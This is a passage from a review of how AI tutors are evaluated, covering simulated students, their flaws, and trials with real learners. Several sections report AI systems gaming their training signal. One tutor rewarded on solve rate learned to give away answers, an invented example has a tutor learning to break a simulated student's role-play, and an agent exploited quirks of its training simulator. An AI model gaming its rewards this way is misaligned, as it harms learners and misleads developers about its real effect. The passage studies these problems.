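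Leaks can also change which kinds of teaching appear to work. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compares how well learners revised their answers after different kinds of AI feedback. The researchers first excluded feedback that gave away the answer, then repeated the analysis with it included. Two differences between kinds of feedback were significant only when the leaks were included, while three others were significant either way. Excluding data also makes differences harder to detect, so leaks may not fully explain the change.

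A conversation can still give away the answer after the final answer is deleted. If the tutor has written "now divide 40 by 0.8", the student model only has to do the arithmetic. A new problem is a better check because the old answer doesn't solve it, but a model that already knows the method can still solve it by no longer pretending not to know.

Profile leakage makes a tutor look better at adapting to individuals than it is. Suppose the simulated student's prompt includes "understands fractions only from diagrams", and the tutor receives the same profile. The tutor draws a diagram, and the student says it understands. Both models followed the same line of text, and a real student with that description might still have been confused. Adak and colleagues suggest testing for this by changing the profile. If a simulated student with the same skills but a stated preference for stories stops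 learning from diagrams, the stated preference is producing the result.

None of these papers measures how much profile leakage adds to a tutor's score. A description of the learner can also make a simulator look more realistic than it is. In Scarlatos and colleagues' comparison, the summary did this by revealing mistakes that the model had to predict.

### Students who never give up or forget

Real students lose interest and stop reading. *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored students played by GPT-3.5. Ten found the simulated students rather attentive. Eight said that some of their own students give up or go quiet when stuck, which the simulated students never did. Teachers also described simulated students who agreed too readily and whose knowledge jumped ahead instead of building gradually.

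The simulated students wrote 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for students in datasets of human teaching. Those datasets cover mathematics classrooms and language tutoring, so they are not an exact match. In a closer comparison, Scarlatos and colleagues found that a prompted model given an example dialogue averaged about 11 words per message, while the real students averaged four. Their prompted models also made too few off-topic remarks and simple acknowledgements.

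Even simulated students who are meant to be difficult can be too capable. *TutorUp* (2025) describes a system that trains tutors using simulated students who have lost interest, and two participants complained that these students were "too smart". In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), trainee teachers made the same complaint about a simulated fifth-grader, who also talked too much.

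A cooperative simulated student can inflate the score of a tutor that relies on the student's patience. If a tutor writes five paragraphs and then asks ten questions, the language model reads every word and answers all ten, while a real student might leave after the third. Developers can compare simulated students' message lengths, silences and abandoned sessions with those of real students, then make some simulated students leave at realistic rates and see whether the same tutor still scores highest. There is good evidence that simulated students behave too well, but the effect on tutors' scores is inferred. Some students simulated by GPT-3.5, however, kept repeating the same wrong answer, which would lower a tutor's score.

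Simulated students also don't forget the way people do, because a language model that doesn't change during tutoring has either a perfect memory of it or none. If the developer leaves the conversation in the prompt, a test "a month later" gives the same result as one straight afterwards, and if the developer deletes it, the whole gain disappears. Neither result measures retention. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, students who reread a passage did better after five minutes than students who practised recalling it, but worse after a week. A simulated student that never forgets can show only the five-minute result, so it would favour rereading, even though rereading works worse in the long run.

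Martynova and colleagues suggest adding forgetting to simulated students. A simulator that tracks each skill separately could lower the skill levels over time, but the developer has to choose the rate. Unless that rate is based on data from real students, the results of a delayed test mostly reflect the developer's assumption. This problem follows from how these simulators work, but no study here measures how often it changes which tutor scores higher.

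### When one model family does every job

A developer may use one company's models to play the student, calculate the reward and judge the teaching. If these models share a bias toward, say, long and orderly explanations, the simulated student responds well to them and the judge gives them high scores. The scores then agree, but they are not independent. Adak and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with models from other families and checking the results with people.

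Several models can agree and still be wrong. Xu and colleagues used four models from three companies to judge whether simulated pupils had departed from their profiles. At least three of the four agreed in 86% of cases, but people who reviewed about 200 of those cases agreed with the majority only 81% of the time.

### Training a tutor against a faulty simulator

A fault that adds little to a tutor's score can become much more serious when developers train the tutor on that score, since the training favours replies that score well only because of the fault.

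Suppose a tutor has two ways of replying. A careful explanation raises the simulated student's solve rate by 15 points and would do the same for a real student. The message "You know this, now do it properly" raises the simulated student's solve rate by 25 points, because the model stops playing a struggling student, but it does not help a real student. Training increases the tutor's use of this message from 5% of the time to 95%.

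| | Average gain, simulated student | Average gain, real student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 points | 14.25 points |
| After training | 24.5 points | 0.75 points |

In these invented figures, the simulator overstated the tutor's effect by about one point before training and by almost 24 points after it. The developer would see only the first column and conclude that training had worked.

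The same thing happened when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded their tutor only for the solve rate, and it learned to give away answers. Without real students, they could measure how much more often the tutor did this as training went on, but not how much it would hurt students' learning.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides related evidence from AI agents that carry out tasks for users. The researchers trained an agent with a language model playing the user, then tested it with both that model and GPT-4.1. When the training user's replies varied little, the agent kept scoring well with that user throughout training, but its score with GPT-4.1 rose at first and then fell. This suggests that the agent had begun to exploit quirks of the user it trained with. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. Yang and colleagues similarly trained their chess tutor against a simulator of many players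 so that it would not adapt to one person's habits.

Testing with a second model is easy and can reveal quirks of the first, but it can't reveal a fault that both share. Almost any current language model can do school mathematics, so a tutor that has learned to make one stop imitating a student may do the same to another. Scarlatos and colleagues therefore recommend thorough tests with real students before any wide release.

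## What happens when simulated and real people use the same system

The most direct way to measure how much a simulator overstates learning would be to give real and simulated learners the same tutor and the same tests before and after tutoring, then compare their gains. No published study seems to have done this with language models playing the students. Existing comparisons cover other outcomes, such as whether users liked the tutor, got the right answer with its help, or followed its advice.

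The closest study used a cognitive model, an older kind of simulated learner that starts without the skill. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) used data from an experiment in which 79 students practised 48 fraction problems on a computer tutor, some working on one type at a time and others on mixed types. All the students then took an eight-problem test without hints or feedback. MacLellan created a simulated learner for each student and gave it the same practice problems in a copy of the tutor, then a test under similar rules.

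Mixed practice lowered scores during practice and raised them on the test, for real students and simulated learners alike. It multiplied real students' odds of solving a test problem by 2.35 and simulated learners' odds by 7.75. The simulation probably overstated the effect, although the figure for real students is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.5). The simulated learners also knew nothing about fractions at the start and got every first problem wrong, while the real students got 54% of theirs wrong.

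In a second experiment, 202 people had to work out the rule behind an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic puzzle, so prior knowledge helped them little. The simulation matched people much more closely than in the first experiment. On two versions of the puzzle, people solved 19.1% and 8.8%, and simulated learners solved 19.6% and 10.0%. These are practice scores, however. MacLellan also simulated both experiments after they had finished, so the model has not yet predicted a result in advance. Success with a cognitive model is also weak evidence about language models that learn from conversation. Weitekamp and colleagues compared language models with students, but only on errors during practice.

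### Ratings of mathematics tutors

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between people and nine language models, 450 about mathematics and the rest about writing documents. For the mathematics conversations, 66 online workers chose challenging problems, worked on them with an AI tutor, submitted an answer and rated the tutor from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in conversations with the same tutors, and was used again to rate the tutors.

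With a basic prompt, the simulated users wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. Adding a profile of how each person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification, cut this to 24. It also raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. For writing, a fuller profile raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated mathematics conversation cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one. Overall, the researchers estimated that simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

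A correlation of 0.77 is close to the highest this method could reach, because GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated at only 0.83 with the users' own. But the researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce, and a developer testing a new tutor has no such conversation. They also calculated the correlation from 27 averages, one for each tutor at each of three difficulty levels. Some of the agreement may therefore come from people and simulators both giving lower ratings on harder problems, which would not help anyone choose a tutor.

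Nobody tested the participants without the tutor, so the outcomes are users' opinions and how well they performed with its help. These two measures can rank models differently. When the researchers used their best simulator to compare 18 models, GPT-4o received a higher rating than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (8.84 against 8.70), but its simulated users reached the right answer on 76% of problems, against 90% for Claude's.

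### A tutor that went from simulation to a classroom

*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring system at Abertay University in Scotland with three modes: a chat that answers questions, a tutor that asks guiding questions, and a quiz. Its developers first tested it in 14,143 interactions with six types of simulated learner. They then offered it to 41 master's students on a machine-learning course, eight of whom answered a survey.

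| Mode | Simulated learners | Eight students |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Found relevant course material every time; answer quality 0.88 out of 1 | All 8 called the answers accurate and relevant |
| Tutor | Suitability of feedback 0.81, just above the target of 0.80 | 3 of 8 agreed that it adapted properly when they were unsure |
| Quiz | Match with course content 0.75, below the target of 0.80 | All 8 said the questions matched the course |
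| Quiz: technical faults | Not simulated | 2 of 8 reported repeated questions |

Results from simulated and real learners differed most clearly in the tutor mode. Seven of the eight students said its questions helped them think more deeply, but one had resorted to pasting LEA's own text back to it to move the conversation along, and two found its encouragement artificial. There was some sign of trouble in the simulation, where one measure was lower for learners with little knowledge, but this wasn't visible in the overall score. The test was also circular in one respect, because the simulated learners' states came from the same family of formulas that LEA uses to estimate a learner's mental effort and motivation.

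Eight volunteers can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. Even if they were a random sample, 3 out of 8 would be consistent with about 9% to 76% of students. Five of the eight had used LEA only once or twice. Three agreed with a statement that they did not trust the chat's information, although all eight said elsewhere that they trusted LEA to be accurate, so some may have agreed with statements without reading them closely. The survey also asked for opinions, while a language model scored the simulated sessions against a rubric, so the two columns of the table don't measure quite the same thing, and neither study tested learning.

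### What students do with a hint

*PARASTUDENT* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated students more closely with real behaviour, using data from a large programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students in the course can resubmit their code until it passes every test, and an AI tutor comments on each failed attempt. The researchers fine-tuned small language models on 6,911 submissions from one semester. They then had these models and several prompted ones predict what students in another semester would submit next, given the students' earlier attempts and the tutor's comments.

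On problems absent from the training data, prompted GPT-5 wrote much better code than the real students did. The share of tests its code passed differed from the real student's by 58 percentage points on average. The best fine-tuned model was still off by 27 points on individual submissions, but its pass rates across all submissions had nearly the same distribution as the students'. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how a class will respond.

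The researchers also measured whether students applied the tutor's comments correctly, using GPT-4.1 to judge each change to the code. They split the students' series of attempts at the median by how successfully the students used the comments. Given one series from each half, the best simulator scored the more successful one higher about 80% of the time. Prompted models did so 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Unlike the guidance-responsiveness score in StudentSim, which is higher for simulators that always accept good advice, this test requires a simulator to reproduce cases where students misapplied advice.

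This comparison comes nearest to measuring response fidelity of the tutoring comparisons with language models, but it covers only the next attempt. The simulator always started from a real student's previous work, so its errors could not build up over a whole session. All the comments came from the same tutor, so the results don't show whether the simulator could be used to identify the better of two tutors. A student can also fix a program by following a comment without being able to write the next program alone.

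### Customers, doubts and disagreements

The largest comparisons come from customer service. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order, and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the customer role, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks.

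The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The simulated customers supplied details before the agent asked for them, and they complained less when it made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained for simulation than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models failing to follow the task instructions.

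Prompting did not easily fix the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found. The prompt made some behaviours more human, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from those of real users.

A simulator can underestimate people's success on some tasks and overestimate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran tau-bench's shopping tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five, and gave them to people. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customers had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated success rate was 60%. Because the errors partly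 cancelled out, the average rates across all levels were much closer, at 45% for Americans and 50% for the simulation.

Luck may explain part of the result on the hardest tasks. A task with a 30% success rate will still fail five times in a row about one time in six, so some tasks labelled hardest were probably easier than they looked. Luck does not readily explain the overstatement on moderate tasks, though three tasks per level is a small sample.

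The simulation also matched some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If simulated students have similar biases, a tutor could appear to work equally well for everyone in simulation but work badly for some real students.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined how users respond when an assistant disagrees with them, which matters directly to tutoring. Huang took 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had a simulator write the user's next message. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, wrote objections 27.1% of the time in both cases.

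Luna's objections depended more on whether the assistant was right than real users' objections did. When the assistant endorsed a belief that another model judged correct, Luna objected 16% of the time, compared with 58% when the belief was judged incorrect. For real users, the figures were 7% and 12%. Luna was often disputing a belief it was supposed to hold. If a tutor mistakenly confirms a student's misconception, such a simulator may correct the mistake and so hide the harm to a real student who believes the tutor.

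Not every simulator failed in this way. Claude Opus 5.5 objected much more often after challenges than after endorsements, as people do, but it objected too often in both cases (43% and 24%). Huang also cites an experiment in which people and simulated versions of them responded similarly to changes in the assistant. Given these results, we can't judge language models as users in general, and developers have to check the particular simulator they use. Language models also did most of Huang's labelling, and some of the other models used as judges found a smaller difference between Luna and real users.

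### Ranking tutors and estimating gains

Developers can defend simulation by arguing that, to choose between two versions of a tutor, they often need to know only which one teaches more, not how much it teaches. A simulator that doubled every gain would give a school the wrong idea of what to expect, but it would still rank the two versions correctly.

Suppose three tutors raise real students' scores on an unassisted test by 12, 8 and 3 points. A simulator doubles each gain and then adds 10 points. The third tutor also gives away answers, which adds another 30 points to its simulated gain if the simulated student is tested on the same problems.

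| Tutor | Real gain | Simulated gain, no leak | Simulated gain, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains and sets practice | 12 | 34 | 34 |
| B: gives short hints | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| C: tells students the answer | 3 | 16 | 46 |

Without the leak, the simulator greatly overstates every tutor's gain but still ranks the tutors correctly. The leak moves the worst tutor, C, to first place. An error that favours one tutor changes the ranking only if it is larger than the gap the simulator would otherwise show. C's real gain is 9 points lower than A's, and the simulator doubles that gap to 18, so C overtakes A only if the leak adds more than 18 points to C's simulated gain. It overtakes B if the leak adds more than 10. The simulator therefore has to be more accurate when the tutors are closer, as successive versions of one tutor usually are.

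MacLellan's fraction experiment fits the defence, since the simulated learners favoured the right method of practice but probably exaggerated its advantage. SimulatorArena supports the defence for users' ratings. Neither customer-service study can test it, because each compared people and simulators on only one agent.

Simulated users can rank conditions accurately and still be far off on how often people rely on AI. In an earlier experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answers covered five subjects in confident, moderate or hesitant wording, which made 15 conditions, each with its own rate of reliance. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared these published rates with the choices of language models. One model, Qwen2.5 72B, put the conditions in nearly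 the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87), but its rates were wrong by an average of 30.9 percentage points.

Most of that order came from the easy distinction between confident and hesitant answers. People relied on confident answers over 80% of the time and on hesitant ones less than 15% of the time. Wang and Hu show that a rule using only the average rate for each kind of wording, regardless of subject, would have a rank correlation of 0.94. Differences between subjects were much smaller, and Qwen's average error in predicting them was 19.6 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6. The study used older open models and only a summary of the human data, but the statistical problem is general. A simulator could have a high correlation because it separates terrible tutors from decent ones, and still be unable to tell which of two decent ones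 is better.

Ranking tutors correctly also doesn't show that the best one is worth using. If students in the example would have gained 15 points by practising alone, all three tutors made them learn less. Researchers can't make that comparison with a typical simulated learner, because a language model with fixed weights doesn't get better at algebra by working through a page of problems.

### Uses that the evidence supports

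Simulation is most reliable for finding faults. If a simulated student says it is lost and the tutor repeats the same question five times, a developer can see the problem in the conversation, even if the student is unrealistic. Simulated students can also try thousands of unusual messages before real students use the tutor. But a simulation that finds no faults is weak evidence that the tutor has none. LEA's simulation did not reveal the repeated quiz questions, and Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and real conversations failed for different reasons. The agent was to blame for 49% of the simulated failures they examined but only 24% of the real ones, which more often began with the user.

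Screening is the next most defensible use. A developer with 20 versions of a tutor can use simulation to discard those that give wrong answers or ignore the student, and then test the best few with people. ParaStudent could similarly pick out comments that students are likely to misapply, for a teacher to review. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026) describes an approach, based on records of real students, that compares how efficiently simulated learners progress with more or less control over which problem comes next, and uses the results to choose which designs to test in classrooms. Screening can still discard the best tutor if its strength is something the simulator models poorly, such as keeping bored students working, so it makes sense to include a few low-ranked versions in the human test as a check.

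Some uses of simulated students don't require them to learn. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, finds them useful for estimating the difficulty of exam questions and for letting new teachers practise without real pupils. It recommends using simulated students to aid analysis, not to replace people.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulated users to compare many AI agents, then have real people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty, and report whether the ranking changes. For an AI tutor, the people would also have to take a test without the tutor's help.

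### Validating a simulator for claims about learning

Before developers can use simulated gains as evidence of real ones, they need to show that the two agree. A validation study could work as follows:

1. Choose several tutors that differ in known ways, including one that gives away answers, and add a group that practises without a tutor.
2. Assign real students to these conditions at random, and test them without AI before and after.
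3. Match simulated learners to the real students' first test results and errors, put them through the same conditions and tests, and record the predictions before looking at the students' final scores.
4. Compare the differences between conditions as well as the average gains, overall and for different groups of students.

Ranking the tutors correctly is stronger evidence for a simulator when there are more of them, because random ranking gets the whole order right one time in six with three tutors and one time in 120 with five. The real results also vary by chance, so even a second group of students would not reproduce them exactly. Wang and Hu allow for this by estimating how closely a repeat of the human experiment would match the original (an average error of 3.5 points for differences between subjects) and judging the simulators against that figure.

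The average gains of simulated and real learners could match only because two errors cancel out, as they nearly did in *Lost in Simulation*. Adak and colleagues therefore recommend also checking which errors learners make, how long their misconceptions last, and how they recover. Developers who build a simulator from some students' data need to test it against different students.

Trials with real learners are beginning to produce data for checking simulated ones. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a US exam for admission to graduate school, took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and then took a second test with different questions. Simulated learners could go through the same sessions and tests. If their results closely matched the students', that would support using the simulator for similar students, material and tutors over the same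 period. It would not support using the simulator to predict retention a month later or to evaluate a new tutor that developers had trained against it.

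## Which tests can show that a person has learned

After an hour with a tutor, a student may be able to solve only the problems they covered, or new ones too, and may remember how for a day or for years. No single test can distinguish all these outcomes. The second test in *StudentBench* had new questions, so a higher score reflects more than remembered answers. But students took both tests in the same session, so the second can't show how long the gain lasts.

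| Test | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | What students could do before they started | Whether the tutor helped |
| Unassisted test straight after | Whether they can do the work once the help has gone | Whether they will remember it |
| Delayed unassisted test | Retention | Whether they can use it elsewhere |
| Near transfer: new problems of the practised kind | Whether they learned a method and not just an answer | Whether they can tell when the method applies |
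| Far transfer: problems from another topic or in an unfamiliar form | Whether they can apply what they learned more widely | Why they failed, if they did |
| Standardised test by an outside body | Whether they improved in the subject as a whole | Gains too narrow for a broad test to detect |

Researchers can combine these. A test a month later can include both familiar and unfamiliar problems, for example.

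### Adjusting for the starting score

Even with random assignment, one group may start slightly ahead by luck. A pretest measures that lead. The standard analysis then allows for it with a regression, which fits this equation to everyone's scores:

final score = a + b × (assigned to the tutor) + c × (pretest score) + error

"Assigned to the tutor" is 1 for people in the tutor group and 0 for everyone else. The number b is the estimated intention-to-treat effect of the tutor, meaning how much higher people in the tutor group scored than people in the comparison group with the same pretest score. This method is analysis of covariance (ANCOVA).

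An invented example shows what the adjustment does.

| Group | Pretest | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 44 | 62 |
| Comparison | 40 | 56 |

The tutor group started 4 points ahead and finished 6 points ahead. Subtracting the starting lead gives an effect of 2 points, which is too low because a high pretest score is partly luck, and luck doesn't carry over to the next test. Suppose that within each group, students who were 10 points ahead on the pretest finished 6 points ahead on average, so the slope c is 0.6. A starting lead of 4 points then predicts a final lead of 2.4, and the adjusted effect is 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 points.

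If researchers repeated a randomised trial many times, all three methods would be right on average, but the adjusted estimate would usually vary least. If pretest and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the pretest removes about half of the variance in final scores (0.7² = 0.49), which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of students. Adjustment can't ensure a fair comparison when students chose whether to use the tutor, because two students with the same pretest score may still differ in how hard they work.

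*StudentBench* applies the method to each student's gain instead of the final score. This gives the same b, because subtracting the pretest from both sides of the equation changes only c. Contractor and Reyes studied undergraduates reading and writing about an unfamiliar topic. They started with a long list of baseline measures, including a pretest, college grades and admissions scores, then used a statistical procedure to select those that predicted either the outcome or the group a student was assigned to.

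A pretest can also mislead if the final test is easier or harder than the pretest. *StudentBench* used two versions of each test and randomly varied which came first, so a difference in difficulty would not look like learning. Students can also learn from the pretest itself. Everyone in *StudentBench*, including the group with no tutor, spent about five minutes reviewing their pretest mistakes, so learning from the pretest could not explain a difference between the groups.

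### What students think they learned

Students' ratings of their own knowledge are much easier to collect than test scores, but they can miss a benefit that a test detects. Contractor and Reyes collected both. Students without AI rated their knowledge of the topic at 1.56 out of 10 on average before the session and 4.79 afterwards. The ratings of students with AI rose by almost exactly the same amount (the estimated effect of AI access was 0.02 points), but these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the test than those without AI.

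Students can notice that they know more than they did an hour ago, but they can't observe how much they would have learned some other way, which a trial measures. Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate AI's effect on their scores. Those who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.2 points, and those who had used it thought it had raised theirs by 3.8. The measured effect a week later was 5.1 points.

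Satisfaction is no better as a substitute, because it isn't evidence of students' proficiency. The students with AI enjoyed the task 13% more and also learned more, but in the German physics trial described earlier, students enjoyed the chatbot more without learning significantly more. A school still has reason to ask whether students like a tutor, since students may stop using one they dislike.

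### Straight after the lesson

A trial by Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, published in 2025, produced one of the strongest results on an AI tutor. Physics students learned from either an AI tutor tailored to their course or an active-learning class. The two groups scored at the same level on a test before the lesson. On the test after it, the average score was 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 with the class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course engagement doubled* (2024).

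Students took one test before the lesson and one after it, so the difference is good evidence that they learned more physics from the AI lesson. It doesn't show that they remembered more at the end of the course, because an early lead can reverse within a week, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment.

### From the same question to a new topic

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, describes a 2025 trial in five UK secondary schools. The trial measured three outcomes, each more demanding for the student than the last. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them help and then showed them the same question again.

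The study randomly assigned 91 students to receive a written hint about their mistake and the other 74 to work with a tutor by text chat. In each chat session, the tutor was either a human alone or LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every LearnLM message before it was sent.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
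| Got any question in the unit right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Answering the same question correctly after tutoring is weak evidence of learning. The student has just discussed that question with the tutor, and on a four-option question, a student who only rules out their original wrong answer and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time.

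Getting any question in the unit right is a little more demanding, because students who failed again got two attempts at a new question on the same topic. But this measure has a ceiling effect, with scores so close to the maximum that a better tutor could hardly raise them. Students with human tutors succeeded 94.9% of the time, so LearnLM could have improved on that rate by at most 5.1 percentage points. *StudentBench* guarded against the same problem by excluding students who got more than 24 of 27 pretest questions right.

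The first question of the next unit left more room for improvement and tested transfer. Students who had worked with LearnLM were 5.5 points ahead on this question of those who had worked with a human tutor alone. The transfer was fairly near, because the new unit covered a different topic but built directly on the previous one.

LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain. The 95% credible interval for the success rate is 61.1% to 71.2% for LearnLM and 55.8% to 65.4% for human tutors. The overlap doesn't settle whether the two rates differ. They would be equal only if LearnLM's true rate were near the bottom of its range and the human tutors' true rate were near the top of theirs, and both together are less likely than either alone.

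The interval for the difference itself, −1.4 to +12.4 points, is more useful. LearnLM could have been slightly worse than the human tutors or much better. From the same calculation, the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM led to more transfer. This is the probability that the difference is above zero, not that it is 5.5 points or large enough to matter. A conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.13, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

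The true uncertainty may be even larger, because the comparison rests on 704 answers from at most 74 students, and answers from the same student tend to be alike. The researchers adjusted for each student's earlier performance, but they describe no other adjustment for repeated answers. They also call the students' understanding "more durable", although they analysed only cases in which the student started the next unit on the same day. The trial therefore provides some evidence that learning transferred to new material, but no evidence that students retained it.

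It also doesn't show what LearnLM would have achieved alone, because qualified teachers supervised it. They sent 74.4% of its drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. They rarely had to correct facts, since a later check found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. The most common reason for editing was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM often kept asking questions after the student had understood, and teachers said that students became frustrated and lost interest. Without supervision, more students might have given up.

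Supervision could also have made LearnLM's advantage look smaller than it was. The teachers who supervised LearnLM also ran the sessions without AI, and some said they had picked up better questions from its drafts. If they used those questions when they taught alone, the students in those sessions benefited from LearnLM too.

### Tests that the tutor's makers did not write

If a test differs from the practice problems only in its numbers, a student can pass it by repeating the steps without understanding them. Developers who write their own test can also favour their tutor without meaning to, because they naturally test what it teaches.

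*StudentBench* hired former exam writers from ETS, which runs the GRE, and the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new questions that matched the real exam in content and difficulty. It avoided old GRE questions because language models may have seen them in training. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on the pretest but never the final test, and the AI tutors were told not to speculate about what would be on it.

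An established exam shows more about what a person has learned, because it covers a whole subject and nobody designed it around the trial. But even a useful tutor may barely affect the results. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied an AI tool that suggests replies to human tutors during online mathematics sessions. They randomly gave access to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 US students in grades 3 to 6. After a session, students took an "exit ticket", a short test on the session's topic that they had to pass to move on.

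In J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, students passed 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. The gain was larger for students of lower-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%. Wang and colleagues adjusted for starting ability using each student's earlier score on MAP, a standardised test taken three times a year.

The researchers had planned to use the end-of-year MAP mathematics score as their main outcome. They dropped this plan because the same student could have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in the next, so there were no separate groups of students to compare. Instead, they projected that a full year of tutoring with the tool might raise MAP scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

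This projection is a rough calculation, not a measured effect. Wang and colleagues found that each additional exit ticket a student completed was associated with a MAP score 0.02 standard deviations higher, so 0.024 standard deviations corresponds to about 1.2 more tickets. But students who complete more tickets may already be better at mathematics or attend more sessions, in which case an extra ticket would add less than 0.02.

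The two results are compatible because an exit ticket covers one topic, while MAP covers mathematics as a whole. The 4 points are the relevant result for a school that wants to know whether students understood a particular lesson, but a school that hopes to raise its exam results should expect a gain closer to the projection. At about $20 per tutor per year, the tool might be worth buying even for a gain that small.

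### A week later

Contractor and Reyes tested students straight after the session and again about a week later, without AI both times.

| | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 5 | 10 |
| Average score without AI access | 56.3% | 49.5% |
| Effect of AI access, in percentage points | +6.7 | +5.1 |
| Effect of AI access, in standard deviations | +0.27 | +0.27 |

The effect fell by about a quarter, from 6.7 to 5.1 percentage points, but it did not change when measured in standard deviations, because scores on the later, longer test were less spread out (a standard deviation of about 19 points, against 25). The two tests also used different questions, and chance alone could explain the drop. The students clearly kept some of their advantage for a week, but exactly how much is uncertain.

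The students also wrote one essay in each session, and those with access to AI could use it only for the first. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to read the chat logs and sort the AI users by how they had used it. About a third had AI do the work for them. This group gained the most on the first essay, scoring 0.54 standard deviations higher than students without access, but scored only 0.02 higher on the second. About half of the users asked AI for help such as explanations. They scored 0.05 higher than students without access on the first essay and 0.22 higher on the second, although the second figure is imprecise. Students chose how to use AI, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall effects.

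A school trial with a one-week delay found a similar gap between practice and later results. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 US middle-school students to different versions of a mathematics platform. Some versions had an AI tutor that gave hints and led students through their mistakes, while the others showed a worked solution after a wrong answer. Some also had a "mastery" rule that required students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

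The platform also randomly assigned each student to practise one of two topics. A week later, everyone answered four questions in class, two on the topic they had practised and two on the other. If the AI tutor had only made students more confident or more willing to try, they should have improved on both topics. An improvement on the practised topic alone would suggest that they had learned the material.

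| What changed | During practice | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery rule added, no AI | Students reaching three correct answers in a row: +28.7 points | No detectable gain |
| AI tutor added, with the mastery rule | Next answer correct after a mistake: +8.5 points | Practised question: 40.2% correct against 37.0% (p = 0.065); unpractised question: almost no difference |

The figures in the table come from the first of two exercises, except the mastery rule's later result, which covers the whole test. Nearly everyone reached the first exercise. Students with AI worked more slowly and had less time for the second, so results from the second exercise reflect both how well they learned and how much they practised.

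The extra practice under the mastery rule made no measurable difference a week later, though a company that counted runs of correct answers would have reported a large success. Students may have reached three correct answers in a row by understanding the method, by repeating similar questions, or by luck.

The result for the AI tutor is more encouraging but not conclusive. It falls just short of the usual standard for significance, and the researchers singled it out from several outcomes because it was the easiest to interpret. It also rests on one question per student, so it is noisy even with thousands of students. Still, the gain of about 3 points is not trivial, since practising the first exercise raised later scores by only 4.3 points among students with neither AI nor the mastery rule.

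The trial also shows why researchers should adjust only for things they measured before assignment. Students with AI were 10.4 percentage points less likely to reach the fifth practice question. Those who did reach it may have been quicker or more able than the students without AI who reached it, so comparing only these students would undo the randomisation.

### Why someone has to watch

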